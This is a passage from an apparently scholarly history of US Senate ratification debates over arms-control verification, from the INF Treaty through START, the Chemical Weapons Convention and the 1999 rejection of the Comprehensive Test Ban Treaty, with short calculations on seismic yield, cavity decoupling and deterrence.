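Dewey believed that Moscow was bluffing about inspection and would never open its territory as far as the Americans had proposed. Less than four months later, Moscow signed a treaty that opened its declared bases and let Americans live beside a missile factory. It is unknown whether Moscow would have accepted inspections anywhere in the country, because Washington had stopped asking for them.

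### Hidden missiles and reusable warheads

Critics of the treaty objected mainly that the United States did not know how many SS-20s existed. Its satellites counted missile canisters and the garages that housed them. Estimates of spare missiles ranged from one to five per launcher, or 440 to 2,200 spares for 440 launchers. In 1986 the Joint Chiefs of Staff had listed 36 SS-20 launchers as "currently unlocated".

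The Soviet Union declared 650 SS-20s. The Defense Intelligence Agency believed that it had about 1,000, while CIA estimates were closer to the Soviet figure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arms Pact Defenders Fire Back at Helms*. Jesse Helms, now the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, wrote to Reagan that officials might tone down the higher estimate, and urged him to suspend the ratification debate until the agencies had settled the dispute. Helms spoke of up to 300 extra missiles. At three warheads each, they could have carried 900 warheads, slightly more than the 856 that Hafemeister counts on all the American missiles the treaty eliminated.

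The worry about numbers extended beyond the treaty's opponents. Before the signing, the House Intelligence Committee published the results of a three-year study of monitoring. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unequipped to Verify Some Cuts in Missiles, Report Warns*, the study found that American surveillance could not monitor the large stocks of undeployed missiles with high confidence.

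The inspectors could not settle the question, because they could check only the items and sites Moscow had listed. The Soviets later destroyed 654 SS-20s, almost exactly the number they had declared, but they could still have left other missiles off the list. Even far wider access might not have reassured doubters. Ifft recalls how long it took to convince people that Iraq had no Scud missiles, although inspectors there could go anywhere.

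Critics also pointed out that the treaty required the destruction of missiles but not of their warheads. Before destroying a missile, each side could remove its warhead and guidance system for reuse. A Soviet warhead from a scrapped SS-20 could go onto a missile that the treaty allowed, or onto a hidden SS-20. This objection was weak because counting warheads would have required inspectors to handle the most secret objects either country had. Ifft wrote a quarter of a century later that no agreement had yet limited warheads in storage. A warhead also needs a missile to carry it, and missiles were much easier to find and to watch being destroyed.

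The Heritage Foundation complained that the treaty set no penalty for violations and that inspection alone gave Moscow no reason to comply. Robert Dole, the Republican leader in the Senate, supported the treaty but wanted to answer this concern. According to *Ratifications of I.N.F. pact begin* (The Press, 1988), he favoured an amendment that would commit the United States to suspend its obligations or "take some proportionate response" if the Soviets cheated.

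### The administration's answer and the Intelligence Committee's judgment

Paul Nitze, whose definition of effective verification became the administration's test, conceded to the Foreign Relations Committee that critics were right that no system could guarantee the Soviets had not hidden some missiles "within the great expanses of the Soviet Union". But he argued, according to the press report *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, that the Soviets could keep a militarily significant secret force only "at great cost and risk". They could not test the missiles in flight, so they would have less confidence in the weapons each year.

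Missiles that already exist are the worst case for the timing condition $T_d + T_r < T_a$, because a government could use them almost at once, which puts $T_a$ close to zero. Nitze claimed that hidden missiles would be worth little, and less as they aged, not that the United States would find them in time. His argument was plausible over ten years but weak for the first two or three, when the missiles would still have been nearly new and their crews recently trained.

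The administration had a better argument for those early years. The treaty eliminated only about 3 percent of the two countries' nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union could have hit targets in Western Europe with the long-range missiles it was allowed to keep. Three hundred hidden SS-20s would have embarrassed Washington but added little to what Moscow could already do. The Foreign Relations Committee concluded in its report that worries about undetected violations were probably unfounded, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Today Will Urge Senate OK of INF Treaty*.

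The Select Committee on Intelligence studied verification in much more detail than an unclassified debate would have allowed. According to its *Report of the Select Committee on Intelligence* (1989), it began its review during the negotiations, held 15 closed hearings and examined more than 250 intelligence documents. It wrote a 350-page classified report that covered Soviet motives for cheating and the risk that Soviet inspectors would spy in the United States. It gave the Foreign Relations Committee unclassified findings, and a nine-page public report, the U.S. Senate's *The INF Treaty Monitoring and Verification Capabilities* (1988), followed on 21 April.

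The committee gave a qualified yes. It got the administration to commit to paying for more intelligence collection, which it said was needed to monitor the INF Treaty "satisfactorily" together with future agreements. Its chairman, David Boren, an Oklahoma Democrat, was also pressing for new satellites. The qualification mattered most for later treaties, which might allow some missiles of a type and forbid others, and so lose the advantages of a complete ban.

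### The delay of May 1988

The Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty by 17 votes to 2 in March, with Helms and Larry Pressler, a South Dakota Republican, opposed. Robert Byrd, again the majority leader, planned to begin the floor debate in May. Reagan was due to meet Gorbachev in Moscow on 29 May and wanted the Senate's consent before he went.

American and Soviet officials then disagreed about what inspectors could examine. The most serious dispute was over the SS-25s that left Votkinsk. If the inspectors could not examine them, the Soviets could ship out an SS-20 and call it an SS-25, and the permanent monitoring would be nearly worthless. Boren and William Cohen of Maine, the Intelligence Committee's senior Republican, left a closed meeting unconvinced by the administration's assurances. They said they would advise Byrd and Dole to delay the debate, according to the Los Angeles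 Times' *INF Treaty in Trouble*.

A second problem was that the treaty's text left some doubt about whether it covered "futuristic weapons", missiles of the banned ranges that might one day carry lasers or other exotic devices. The Los Angeles Times' *Way Clear for Final Senate Debate on INF Pact* attributes the delay to both issues. Byrd said that the Senate would not be bound by the date of the summit.

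Leaders of the Senate Intelligence and Armed Services committees then took the unusual step of helping administration officials draft the American negotiating statement on inspection. Secretary of State George Shultz settled the matter with the Soviets in Geneva about two weeks before the final vote. The Soviets confirmed that inspectors could examine SS-25s leaving Votkinsk, and the two sides clarified which kinds of missile the treaty banned. An agreed minute and an exchange of diplomatic notes recorded such understandings, and the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty [INF Treaty]* (1987) prints both with the treaty.

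Ericson had argued in January that the Senate should settle unclear inspection terms before ratification rather than wait for a dispute during an inspection. The May episode supports him, because once the treaty was in force, American inspectors at the gate would have had to argue with Soviet officials who had nothing left to gain by conceding.

Boren and Cohen succeeded without a vote, unlike John Glenn, who had tried to improve SALT II with amendments in 1979 and lost in committee. They asked Moscow to confirm rights that the administration believed it already had, so nobody needed to reopen the treaty. The summit deadline also helped them, because Byrd controlled the Senate's calendar and both governments wanted the treaty ready in time. It probably helped too that neither they nor Byrd wanted to defeat the treaty, so Moscow could expect a concession to bring the vote closer.

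The senators won clearer access at one factory and more money for intelligence, but they did not win back the right to inspect undeclared sites, which was the gap that Helms and Dewey cared about. Some negotiators also doubted that the exercise was worth the trouble. The Foreign Service Journal (2012) recalls hundreds of questions from senators, "many of them of mind-numbing complexity". Sam Nunn wanted assurance that the Soviets would not continue producing a key element of the SS-20, and he got it after American negotiators held a marathon session in Geneva with irritated Soviet counterparts. The account suggests that the treaty had not needed fixing on this point. One senator told his colleagues in June that the treaty was better because of the questions, according to the Congressional Record (1988). Both views could be right, since some of the questions were about Votkinsk but many dealt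 with other matters.

### The amendments and the vote

The floor debate began on 17 May. Opponents offered a series of amendments, most of which would have delayed the treaty until some other condition was met. The Senate usually disposed of them by voting to table them, which sets a proposal aside without a vote on its merits. Voteview (1988), a database of congressional roll calls, and the Los Angeles Times' *Conservatives Rebuffed in Senate as Bid to Amend INF Treaty Text Fails* record these results:

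| Date | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 18 May | Helms: declare the treaty invalid because no Soviet government official had signed it | Tabled, 91-6 |
| 20 May | Symms: wait until the president certifies Soviet compliance with the 1972 ABM Treaty | Tabled, 85-11 |
| 20 May | Symms: the same for the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty | Tabled, 87-10 |
| 20 May | Symms: the same for treaties on biological and chemical warfare | Tabled, 86-11 |
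| 20 May | Symms: the same for SALT II | Tabled, 89-8 |
| 20 May | Humphrey: wait until NATO has supplies for 15 days of conventional defence | Tabled, 73-8 |
| 23 May | Helms: wait until the president certifies the Soviet figures on SS-20s | Tabled, 81-13 |
| 23 May | Humphrey: wait for a treaty that reduces strategic weapons | Tabled, 81-5 |
| 25 May | Helms: allow withdrawal if either side gave false or misleading information | Rejected, 9-89 |
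| 25 May | Hollings: exempt cruise missiles with conventional warheads | Rejected, 28-69 |

Helms's amendment on the SS-20 count was the most direct test of the verification objection, and only 13 senators voted to keep it under consideration. Proposals to delay the treaty over other issues did no better. Steve Symms, an Idaho Republican, wanted Reagan to certify Soviet compliance with other treaties, which Reagan could not honestly have done because his administration had accused Moscow of breaking several of them.

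On 26 May the Senate voted 96 to 0 to write the understandings that Shultz had reached into its approval of the treaty. It also adopted Byrd's condition that the president must interpret the treaty according to the "common understanding" that he and the Senate shared at the time of consent. Twenty Republicans joined the Democrats in voting for the condition. It grew out of a quarrel over the ABM Treaty, which the Reagan administration had claimed it could reinterpret by relying on negotiating records that the Senate had never seen. The condition also affected verification, because it bound the president, though not Moscow, to the explanations that officials had given the Senate. Reagan said he still had concerns about whether it was constitutional (Reagan Library, 1988).

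On 27 May the Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5. The opponents were the Republicans Helms, Symms, Humphrey and Malcolm Wallop of Wyoming, and the Democrat Ernest Hollings of South Carolina. Pressler had voted against the treaty in committee but supported it on the floor. Glenn and Joseph Biden did not vote. Even optimistic supporters had expected perhaps ten opponents, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5*. The treaty entered into force on 1 June.

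### Why critics of SALT II accepted the INF Treaty

Jake Garn, who had attacked SALT II in 1979 over the loss of listening posts in Iran, voted for the INF Treaty. So did Nunn, who had wanted more defence spending in return for his vote on SALT II. Senators like these had good reason to say that their objection had been met. SALT II had depended on satellites and listening posts, while the INF Treaty added inspectors, a full list of missiles and a ban under which even one sighted missile would be a violation. These measures greatly improved verification of the missiles that Moscow declared.

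On-site inspection helped much less with undeclared missiles. By the Defense Intelligence Agency's estimate, more than a third of the SS-20 force was missing from the Soviet list, and most senators voted for the treaty with that dispute unresolved. They could accept the risk partly because the terms were attractive. By Hafemeister's figures, the Soviet Union destroyed missiles able to carry 3,154 warheads, more than three times the American total, so nobody could repeat Henry Jackson's 1979 charge that the terms favoured Moscow. The treaty was also small. Alan Cranston, who strongly supported it, called it "not a substantively significant treaty" and valued it as a foundation for later ones.

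Politics also helped. Reagan had been louder than any other recent president in accusing the Soviets of cheating, so conservative senators found it hard to present themselves as more suspicious than he was. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had ended the debate on SALT II, but Soviet troops began to leave two days before the INF floor debate opened. Byrd and Dole had set up a group of senators to follow the negotiations, so many members knew the terms well before the signing.

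The inspections, the one-sided cuts and the Republican president all arrived together, so the final vote cannot show which of them changed the most minds. The vote on Hollings's amendment is slightly more informative. The United States had agreed to ban conventionally armed cruise missiles partly because monitors could not tell them from nuclear ones, and a crew could swap the warheads after an inspector left. Hollings's amendment would have exempted them, making the treaty harder to verify. It still won 28 votes, more than twice as many as Helms's demand for an accurate count of SS-20s. More than 20 of the senators who supported Hollings's amendment later voted for the treaty.

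## Treaties approved with known monitoring gaps, 1990-1997

Between 1990 and 1997 the Senate approved four treaties that had run into serious monitoring problems. Negotiators solved the problem with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty before the vote, but senators approved the other three knowing that American intelligence would probably miss some kinds of cheating.

| Treaty | Senate vote | Main monitoring weakness | What answered it |
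|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | 98-0, 25 September 1990 | Judging the size of Soviet tests from far away | A new protocol allowing measurements at the test site |
| START I | 93-6, 1 October 1992 | Mobile missiles built or stored in secret | Inspections written into the treaty, and a report on past compliance |
| START II | 87-4, 26 January 1996 | Hidden mobile missiles, and warheads put back on existing ones | A presidential certificate that American monitoring was good enough |
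| Chemical Weapons Convention | 74-26, 24 April 1997 | Small-scale secret production | 28 conditions, including yearly reports on each country of concern |

### Measuring Soviet nuclear tests

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974. It limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and both governments said they would respect the limit while the treaty awaited ratification. It then remained before the Senate for fourteen years, largely because critics doubted that the United States could tell a Soviet test of 150 kilotons from a somewhat larger one.

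American analysts estimated the yield of a Soviet test from the seismic waves that reached distant stations. The magnitude of the waves, $m$, rises with the yield in kilotons, $Y$, roughly as

$$m = a + 0.75\log_{10}Y + b,$$

where $a$ comes from tests in Nevada and $b$ corrects for the different rock at the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. Waves lost less of their strength on the way out of Semipalatinsk, so an explosion there registered as larger than the same explosion in Nevada. Suppose that the analysts set $b$ too low by 0.2. They would then overestimate every Soviet yield by a factor of about 1.85 ($10^{0.2/0.75}$), and a legal test of 100 kilotons would look like an illegal one of 185.

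According to Hafemeister, the correction the government used in 1987, when Reagan charged the Soviets with a likely violation, was much too low. The geophysicists Jack Evernden and Lynn Sykes had correctly argued for a higher value. American scientists settled the matter in 1988 by measuring an explosion at Semipalatinsk with CORRTEX, a cable buried close to the device. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the wave's speed gives the yield without any assumption about how the rock carries seismic waves.

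The protocol that Bush and Gorbachev signed in June 1990 gave each side the right to make such measurements at the other's larger tests. The Senate approved the treaty without a dissenting vote, and Bush withdrew the accusation that year. Hafemeister suspects that the accusation was meant to relieve pressure on Washington to join Gorbachev in a complete ban on testing, and he thinks a more open scientific debate would have made the cable unnecessary. Even if he is right about the motive, the critics had asked for something specific, and once Moscow agreed to it they had nothing left to ask for. Their objection was also unusually easy to meet because it concerned one number that an instrument in the ground could measure at known sites, which would be impossible for weapons hidden in an unknown place.

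### START I and mobile missiles

START I limited each side to 1,600 strategic missiles and bombers, carrying 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules. Mobile missiles were its weak point. Robert Gates, then Director of Central Intelligence, told senators that the most troublesome cheating would be the secret production and deployment of mobile missiles and their launchers. He said the provisions the agencies worried most about monitoring were also the ones where cheating would concern them most. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *START II Treaty* (1995) quotes his testimony and lists START I's safeguards against such cheating. The treaty kept an American post at the Votkinsk factory gate, allowed inspectors to visit suspect sites, and restricted where mobile missiles could be.

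START I also ended the SALT II dispute over encrypted missile-test signals by requiring each side to hand over recordings of its tests and the data needed to interpret them.

By the time of the START vote, senators had new evidence of Soviet dishonesty. In 1990 the United States learned that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had 72 SS-23 missiles that Moscow had not declared. The INF Treaty banned this type of missile, and the American government concluded that the Soviet Union had negotiated the treaty in bad faith. When Larry Pressler asked what would happen to the missiles, the administration answered that the benefits of START should not be delayed until they were destroyed. Only six senators voted no. The Soviet Union had collapsed ten months earlier, which must have made its past conduct seem less pressing. The Senate responded to that conduct by ordering the report that disappointed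 Hafemeister, which compared violations with acts of compliance.

### START II and the 525 warheads

Bush and Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, signed START II in January 1993. It would have cut each side to 3,500 deployed warheads and banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican on the Intelligence Committee, managed the treaty on the Senate floor and gave an unusually frank account of the monitoring gaps (Congressional Record, 1996). He said the intelligence agencies could monitor the destruction of Russia's declared missiles with "virtual certainty", but could not be sure how many undeployed missiles Russia had, some of which might have been undeclared and kept at unidentified sites. They would also find it hard to tell whether a bomber carried more weapons than Russia said.

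The easiest way for Russia to cheat was to put warheads back on its SS-19 missiles. It could keep 105 of them if it reduced each from six warheads to one, but it did not have to replace the platform that held all six. Restoring the other five on every missile would have added 525 warheads, or 15 percent of Russia's permitted total. William Perry, Clinton's defence secretary, had told the Foreign Relations Committee that a militarily significant violation would have to add "many hundreds" of warheads, a standard that reloading every SS-19 would barely have met. The committee set a lower threshold and cared more about extra missiles and bombers than extra warheads, but it recommended the treaty by 18 votes to 0.

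It could do so because the United States could also reload. The committee calculated that American submarine missiles and B-1 bombers could carry enough extra weapons to offset even 2,500 additional Russian warheads. Such a reserve makes the timely-detection condition easier to meet, because the United States needs less time to respond and late detection does less harm. General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added that Russia could already hit every target it needed to with the forces the treaty allowed. He thought cheating would only enlarge Russia's reserve, and that the consequences of being caught would far outweigh this gain.

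Lugar worried less about Russia's intentions than about whether the United States would keep up its monitoring. Douglas MacEachin, a senior CIA official, had described a "steady erosion" of trained analysts working on Russian strategic forces. In 1995 the Pentagon had opposed paying for Cobra Dane, a radar that monitored missile tests, and Congress restored the money. At Lugar's urging, the Senate added a condition that placed no requirements on Russia. It required the president to certify, within 90 days of ratification, that American satellites and other national technical means were sufficient to monitor Russian missiles, and to report how the government would use them.

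James Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican, was among the few opponents. He said effective verification was impossible and listed the treaties that Russia had broken, but he spent more of his speech on missile defence, which he feared Clinton would give up to keep Russia in the treaty.

### Chemical weapons and low confidence

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans its members from developing, producing, stockpiling or using chemical weapons. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons make routine visits to declared plants, and a member that suspects another can demand a challenge inspection elsewhere. Chemical weapons are much harder to monitor than missiles because many of the ingredients have ordinary industrial uses, and a small plant can make a dangerous quantity of nerve agent without looking unusual from above. James Woolsey, Clinton's first Director of Central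 Intelligence, told the Foreign Relations Committee in 1994 that he could not claim high confidence in detecting violations, especially small ones.

Clinton had submitted the convention in November 1993. The committee approved it by 13 votes to 5 in April 1996, but the full Senate did not vote that year. In 1997 Clinton had to deal with Helms, now the committee's chairman, and with Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader. He also had a deadline, because the convention would take effect on 29 April with or without the United States, and a country that joined late would lose its chance of a seat on the executive council for at least a year.

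After a month of bargaining, the two sides had agreed on 28 of the 33 conditions that Republicans wanted, according to Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a New York Democrat (Congressional Record, 1997). In a concession on another subject, the administration promised to submit two missile defence agreements to the Senate. *The Duma-Senate Logjam on Arms Control* (Bunn and Rhinelander, 1997) describes this promise as part of what the administration gave up to get a vote.

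The tenth condition, on verification, cites "the intelligence community's low level of confidence in its ability to monitor compliance" (U.S. Senate, 1997). It calls for briefings at least four times a year and an annual report, in which the president must either certify that each country on the agencies' watch list is complying or explain any doubts and their military significance. These requirements would not make a hidden laboratory easier to find, but they would make it harder for an administration to withhold evidence it already had, which had been one of Humphrey's complaints about SALT I.

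Several other conditions reduced the harm that undetected cheating could do. According to the Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification*, the eleventh required the defence secretary to keep American forces equipped and trained to fight amid chemical contamination. The eighth ordered a review of how the American promise not to use nuclear weapons against countries without them should apply if such a country attacked with chemical weapons. If the president found persuasive evidence of a dangerous violation, the thirteenth required him to consult the Senate and take specified steps against the violator. If the violation lasted more than a year, he had to consult the Senate about whether it still supported staying in the treaty.

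Some of the conditions probably made verification worse, even though senators who wanted them had complained that the convention could not catch cheaters. One barred samples taken in the United States from going to foreign laboratories. Another required a criminal search warrant for a challenge inspection whenever the owner of a site refused entry, although the country requesting the inspection may not yet have the evidence a judge would want. These conditions protected American companies from spying and unreasonable searches, which was a fair concern. But if Russia or Iran claimed the same rights, inspectors there would have to rely on a local laboratory and wait for a local judge, which would help a country that was cheating.

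### The five conditions that the Senate struck out

The administration would not accept the last five conditions, and the Senate voted on each of them on 24 April, after meeting in secret for more than two hours that morning:

- The first would have kept the United States out until Russia ratified the convention and met other requirements.
- The second would have kept it out until China, North Korea, Libya, Syria, Iran, Iraq and other suspect states had joined.
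- The third would have barred inspectors from certain hostile countries.
- The fourth demanded changes to the articles on trade in chemicals and on help with chemical defences.
- The fifth would have made the president certify that American intelligence could detect militarily significant violations with high confidence.

Paul Wellstone, a Minnesota Democrat, said that four of the five conditions would have prevented the United States from joining by the deadline. The fifth condition on the list, which required the president to certify high confidence in verification, was the most direct test of the verification objection in these years. After Woolsey's testimony, no president could honestly have certified this, so a senator who wanted to keep the condition was in effect voting against the treaty. The Senate struck out all five conditions. It was willing to record that confidence was low,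 but not to require high confidence before the United States could join.

The voting rules helped the convention's supporters, because opponents needed about half the Senate to keep a condition in the resolution. Once all 45 Democrats opposed a condition, a handful of Republicans could remove it. But a Republican who lost his condition might then vote against the whole convention. Rod Grams, a Minnesota Republican, had supported the convention with all 33 conditions, and he voted no. The National Center for Public Policy Research's *How Each Senator Voted on the Chemical Weapons Treaty* (1997) counts 29 Republicans for the convention and 26 against. The convention would have failed if eight of its supporters had changed sides.

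### Whether imperfect inspections deter

Supporters argued that inspections would make cheating riskier and more expensive, though they did not claim that inspectors would find every violation. In a floor speech in the Congressional Record, one supporter added that the convention would help American agencies monitor chemical weapons programmes and direct international sanctions at violators.

A simple calculation shows when this works. Let a government gain $G$ if it cheats and escapes notice, and lose $L$ if it is caught, which happens with probability $p$. On average, cheating pays only if $(1-p)G > pL$, which means

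$$p < \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

A 20 percent chance of being caught is enough to make cheating unattractive if the penalty is four times the gain, but the chance has to be 80 percent if the penalty is only a quarter of the gain. Low confidence in detection therefore does not determine whether a treaty deters, and the argument for the Chemical Weapons Convention depended heavily on governments punishing the violators they caught. The precedent was poor, since Iraq killed an estimated 4,000 people with gas in the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988 and faced little punishment at the time. The thirteenth condition, which committed the president to act, therefore did at least as much for deterrence as the reporting requirements did.

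Critics reasonably replied that the most dangerous governments might never join and so would face no inspections. Colin Powell, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, compared rejecting the convention for this reason to refusing to join NATO because Russia was not a member. The comparison was flawed because NATO did not ask its members to disarm. The stronger answer was that the United States was giving up its chemical weapons with or without the convention. Congress had ordered the destruction of the American stockpile in 1985, and the Pentagon thought chemical munitions overrated and unnecessary for deterrence. Rejecting the convention would not have preserved the American arsenal, and it would have left the United States with fewer ways to find other countries' chemical weapons.

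### Why senators tolerated the gaps

An undetected violation is less alarming to a country that did not have to give up anything it wanted to keep under the treaty. To a lesser degree, the United States was also in that position with the other three treaties. It had kept to the 150-kiloton limit for years before it ratified the test ban, and the Joint Chiefs were satisfied with 3,500 warheads.

Military leaders testified for the treaties, and Moynihan could say that every living chairman of the Joint Chiefs from the previous twenty years supported the Chemical Weapons Convention. This support mattered most to senators who could not judge for themselves what was militarily significant.

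Republican presidents had also signed all four treaties. Nixon signed the first and Bush signed the other three, although the Senate did not vote on START II or the convention until Clinton was in office. A Republican who voted against one of Bush's treaties had to explain why Bush had been wrong to sign it, and Bush was still urging the Senate to approve the convention in 1997.

START II and the convention shared these advantages, yet 4 senators voted against START II and 26 against the convention. The convention's worse monitoring probably explains part of the difference. But the convention also exposed private American companies to foreign inspectors, created an international organisation that the United States would help to pay for, and included governments that Republicans trusted even less than Russia's. We can't tell from the vote totals how much each of these factors mattered.

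American chemical manufacturers mostly favoured the Chemical Weapons Convention, since they stood to lose as much as $600 million in sales if the United States stayed out. In the autumn of 1997 Bunn and Rhinelander predicted that many of the Republicans who had just voted for the convention would oppose the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. The Reagan and Bush administrations had opposed negotiating a test ban, and no industry was going to lobby for it as the chemical manufacturers had for the convention.

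## The rejection of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1999

The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which bans every nuclear explosion, however small, two and a half years after it consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention. Clinton had signed the treaty in September 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later. On 13 October 1999, 48 senators voted for it and 51 against, 19 votes short of the 67 it needed. Opponents argued that the United States could not detect small tests by countries such as Russia and China, and that it could not keep its nuclear weapons reliable without testing them.

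### How stations detect a nuclear test

An underground explosion shakes the ground, an explosion in the sea or air sends out sound, and any explosion that leaks releases radioactive material. The treaty set up an International Monitoring System to pick up these signals and send the data to a centre in Vienna. The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) lists four kinds of station:

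| Stations | Number | What they pick up |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | Waves travelling through the ground |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound travelling through the oceans |
| Infrasound | 60 | Very low-pitched sound in the air |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive material in the air |

A cheating state would probably test underground, where it can best hide the explosion and measure how the weapon performed, so the seismic stations matter most. Analysts group signals from the same event and use their arrival times to work out where and when it happened. They then have to decide whether it was an explosion or an earthquake, and the network locates at least 50 earthquakes on a typical day. The two shake the ground differently. An explosion pushes outward on the rock in every direction and makes strong P-waves, the fast waves that compress rock as they travel. In an earthquake, blocks of rock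 slide past each other, making relatively stronger S-waves, the slower waves that shake the rock from side to side.

Seismic stations thousands of kilometres away can record a large nuclear test, but the signal from a test below one kiloton (the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT) may be too weak for them, so analysts need stations within about 1,200 kilometres. After the Soviet Union collapsed, recordings from stations in Central Asia became available, and seismologists found 26 explosions at the Semipalatinsk test site, most of them smaller than a kiloton, that they had missed from farther away.

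The system's designers aimed to detect tests of about one kiloton anywhere in the world, if the testing country did not try to hide them.

### Muffling a test in a cavity

Scientists have known since 1959 that a tester can weaken the seismic signal by setting off the weapon in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. If rock is packed tightly around the weapon, the blast crushes and cracks the rock, sending out strong waves. In a big enough cavity, the hot gas pushes on the walls more gently, so the rock flexes and springs back, and much less of the energy becomes seismic waves.

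Jon Kyl, the Arizona Republican who opened the debate for the treaty's opponents, said a cavity could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 70. A muffled test of 1,000 tons would then look like an ordinary test of about 14 tons ($1000/70 \approx 14$), far below the one-kiloton threshold.

A rough calculation shows how big the cavity would have to be. A kiloton releases $4.2 \times 10^{12}$ joules. If that energy, $E$, simply heated the air in a sealed cavity of volume $V$, the pressure would rise by about $0.4E/V$. A kilometre underground, the rock above presses down with about 25 million pascals. For the gas pressure to stay below that, the cavity would need a volume of at least

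$$V = \frac{0.4 \times 4.2 \times 10^{12}}{2.5 \times 10^{7}} \approx 67{,}000 \text{ cubic metres},$$

which is a sphere about 50 metres across. Miners would have to remove roughly 170,000 tonnes of rock without attracting the attention of anyone studying satellite photographs.

A larger explosion needs a larger cavity. Getting the full muffling effect for a 70-kiloton test would take a cavity about 200 metres across, so muffling is mainly a way to hide tests of a few kilotons or less. Kyl conceded that evasion was expensive and complex, but thought it cheap compared with the rest of a nuclear weapons programme.

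### Kyl and Lugar's case on verification

In a speech on 8 October (Congressional Record, 1999), Kyl adopted the Reagan administration's standard of effective verification. But he considered any test militarily significant if it helped a country maintain its weapons or develop better ones. By that definition, a test could be significant without affecting the military balance, which made the standard much harder to meet.

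Kyl argued that American designers had generally proved new weapons with tests of one to ten kilotons, and he assumed that other countries would also need at least one kiloton. The monitoring system could detect such a test in the open, but not in a cavity. A country could also explode a weapon on a barge in the open ocean, where monitors might detect the test but not identify who was responsible.

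The treaty also does not define a nuclear explosion. John Holum, the State Department official responsible for arms control, told the Senate that the administration had decided at the outset not to seek an agreed definition, because technical terms would have been "extremely difficult, and possibly counterproductive". The lack of a definition left a dispute about two kinds of experiment. In a subcritical experiment, conventional explosives compress nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. A hydronuclear experiment starts a very small one, which may release less energy than four pounds of high explosive.

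According to *Lugar Opposes Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Lugar, 1999), the United States believed that the treaty allowed subcritical experiments but banned hydronuclear ones, Russia believed it allowed both, and some other countries believed it banned both. Kyl warned that Russia could learn a good deal from hydronuclear experiments while claiming to comply. Senators had seen Moscow exploit an undefined term before, with the SS-19 under SALT I.

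Richard Lugar had worked to win the Senate's consent to the INF Treaty, both START treaties and the Chemical Weapons Convention, so he was hard to dismiss as an enemy of arms control. A commentary printed in the Congressional Record said that his opposition to the test ban treaty allowed other Republicans to vote against it without much political risk.

Lugar objected particularly to the rules on inspections. If the United States suspected a test, it would need 30 votes on the treaty's 51-member Executive Council to get an inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless that treaty's own executive council votes to stop it. The suspected country could also declare 50 square kilometres of its territory off limits, which reminded Lugar of Iraq's efforts to keep United Nations inspectors out of presidential palaces. The 30-vote rule was a weakness,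 although it would also have protected the United States from unjustified inspections demanded by hostile governments.

Lugar doubted that anyone would punish a violation even if inspectors proved it. The treaty relied on sanctions and, in grave cases, on the United Nations, where Russia and China could veto any Security Council action. Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation made the same point about the veto, and added in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999) that an elaborate monitoring system could mislead people into taking the absence of detected tests as proof that nobody was testing.

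### The events near Novaya Zemlya

On 16 August 1997, seismic stations recorded a small event near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has its nuclear test site. Two days later, the CIA alerted senior officials that Russia had probably tested a nuclear weapon. The National Security Council called a meeting, and the administration summoned the Russian ambassador. Smith (1997), in *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation*, reported two months later that the CIA was still reluctant to call the event an earthquake. The National Academy of Sciences later described it as a small earthquake under the Kara Sea.

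The Vienna system's predecessors could not settle this case by routine methods, which happened once or twice a year, so analysts had to seek data from other stations. The extra data helped, but the American government had accused Russia before its analysts finished their work.

Two more events at Novaya Zemlya in September 1999 were harder to interpret. On 3 October the *Washington Post* reported in *CIA Is Unable to Precisely Track Testing* (Suro, 1999) that the CIA could not monitor small Russian tests precisely enough to ensure compliance with the treaty. According to the article, satellites had repeatedly detected the sort of activity that usually comes before and after a small nuclear test, but the seismic data were too weak to show what had happened in between. Russia said that it had used only conventional explosives. Some American intelligence officials believed that Russia had repeatedly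 broken Boris Yeltsin's promise not to test, but the CIA did not claim to have proof, and officials described its finding as an admission of uncertainty rather than an accusation.

Senate staff had heard about the assessment before Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, scheduled a vote on the treaty. The Federation of American Scientists (2000) called Suro's article one of the most damaging to the treaty's chances and thought the CIA's position ensured that verification would be prominent in the debate. Kyl went further than the CIA, citing a *Washington Times* report that American intelligence agencies believed both Russia and China had tested that year. American officials have recently made similar accusations.

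### The supporters' reply

Sandy Berger, Clinton's national security adviser, answered that the United States would have to monitor Novaya Zemlya whether or not it joined the treaty, so senators should ask whether the treaty would make the job easier. The treaty would add stations, some in places where other governments would never let the United States install its own. William Cohen, the defence secretary, expected several hundred more monitoring sites. The treaty would also let the United States request an inspection, which it otherwise had no right to do.

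Supporters accepted that the system might miss some tests. Harry Reid, a Nevada Democrat, said in the Congressional Record that monitors might miss very small tests and larger ones muffled in cavities. Herb Kohl, a Wisconsin Democrat, argued that tests too small to detect were also too small to matter militarily. Cohen testified that the United States could detect testing on a scale that would let another country undermine the American deterrent. The United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests, more than any other country, and supporters thought a ban would preserve the lead this experience gave it.

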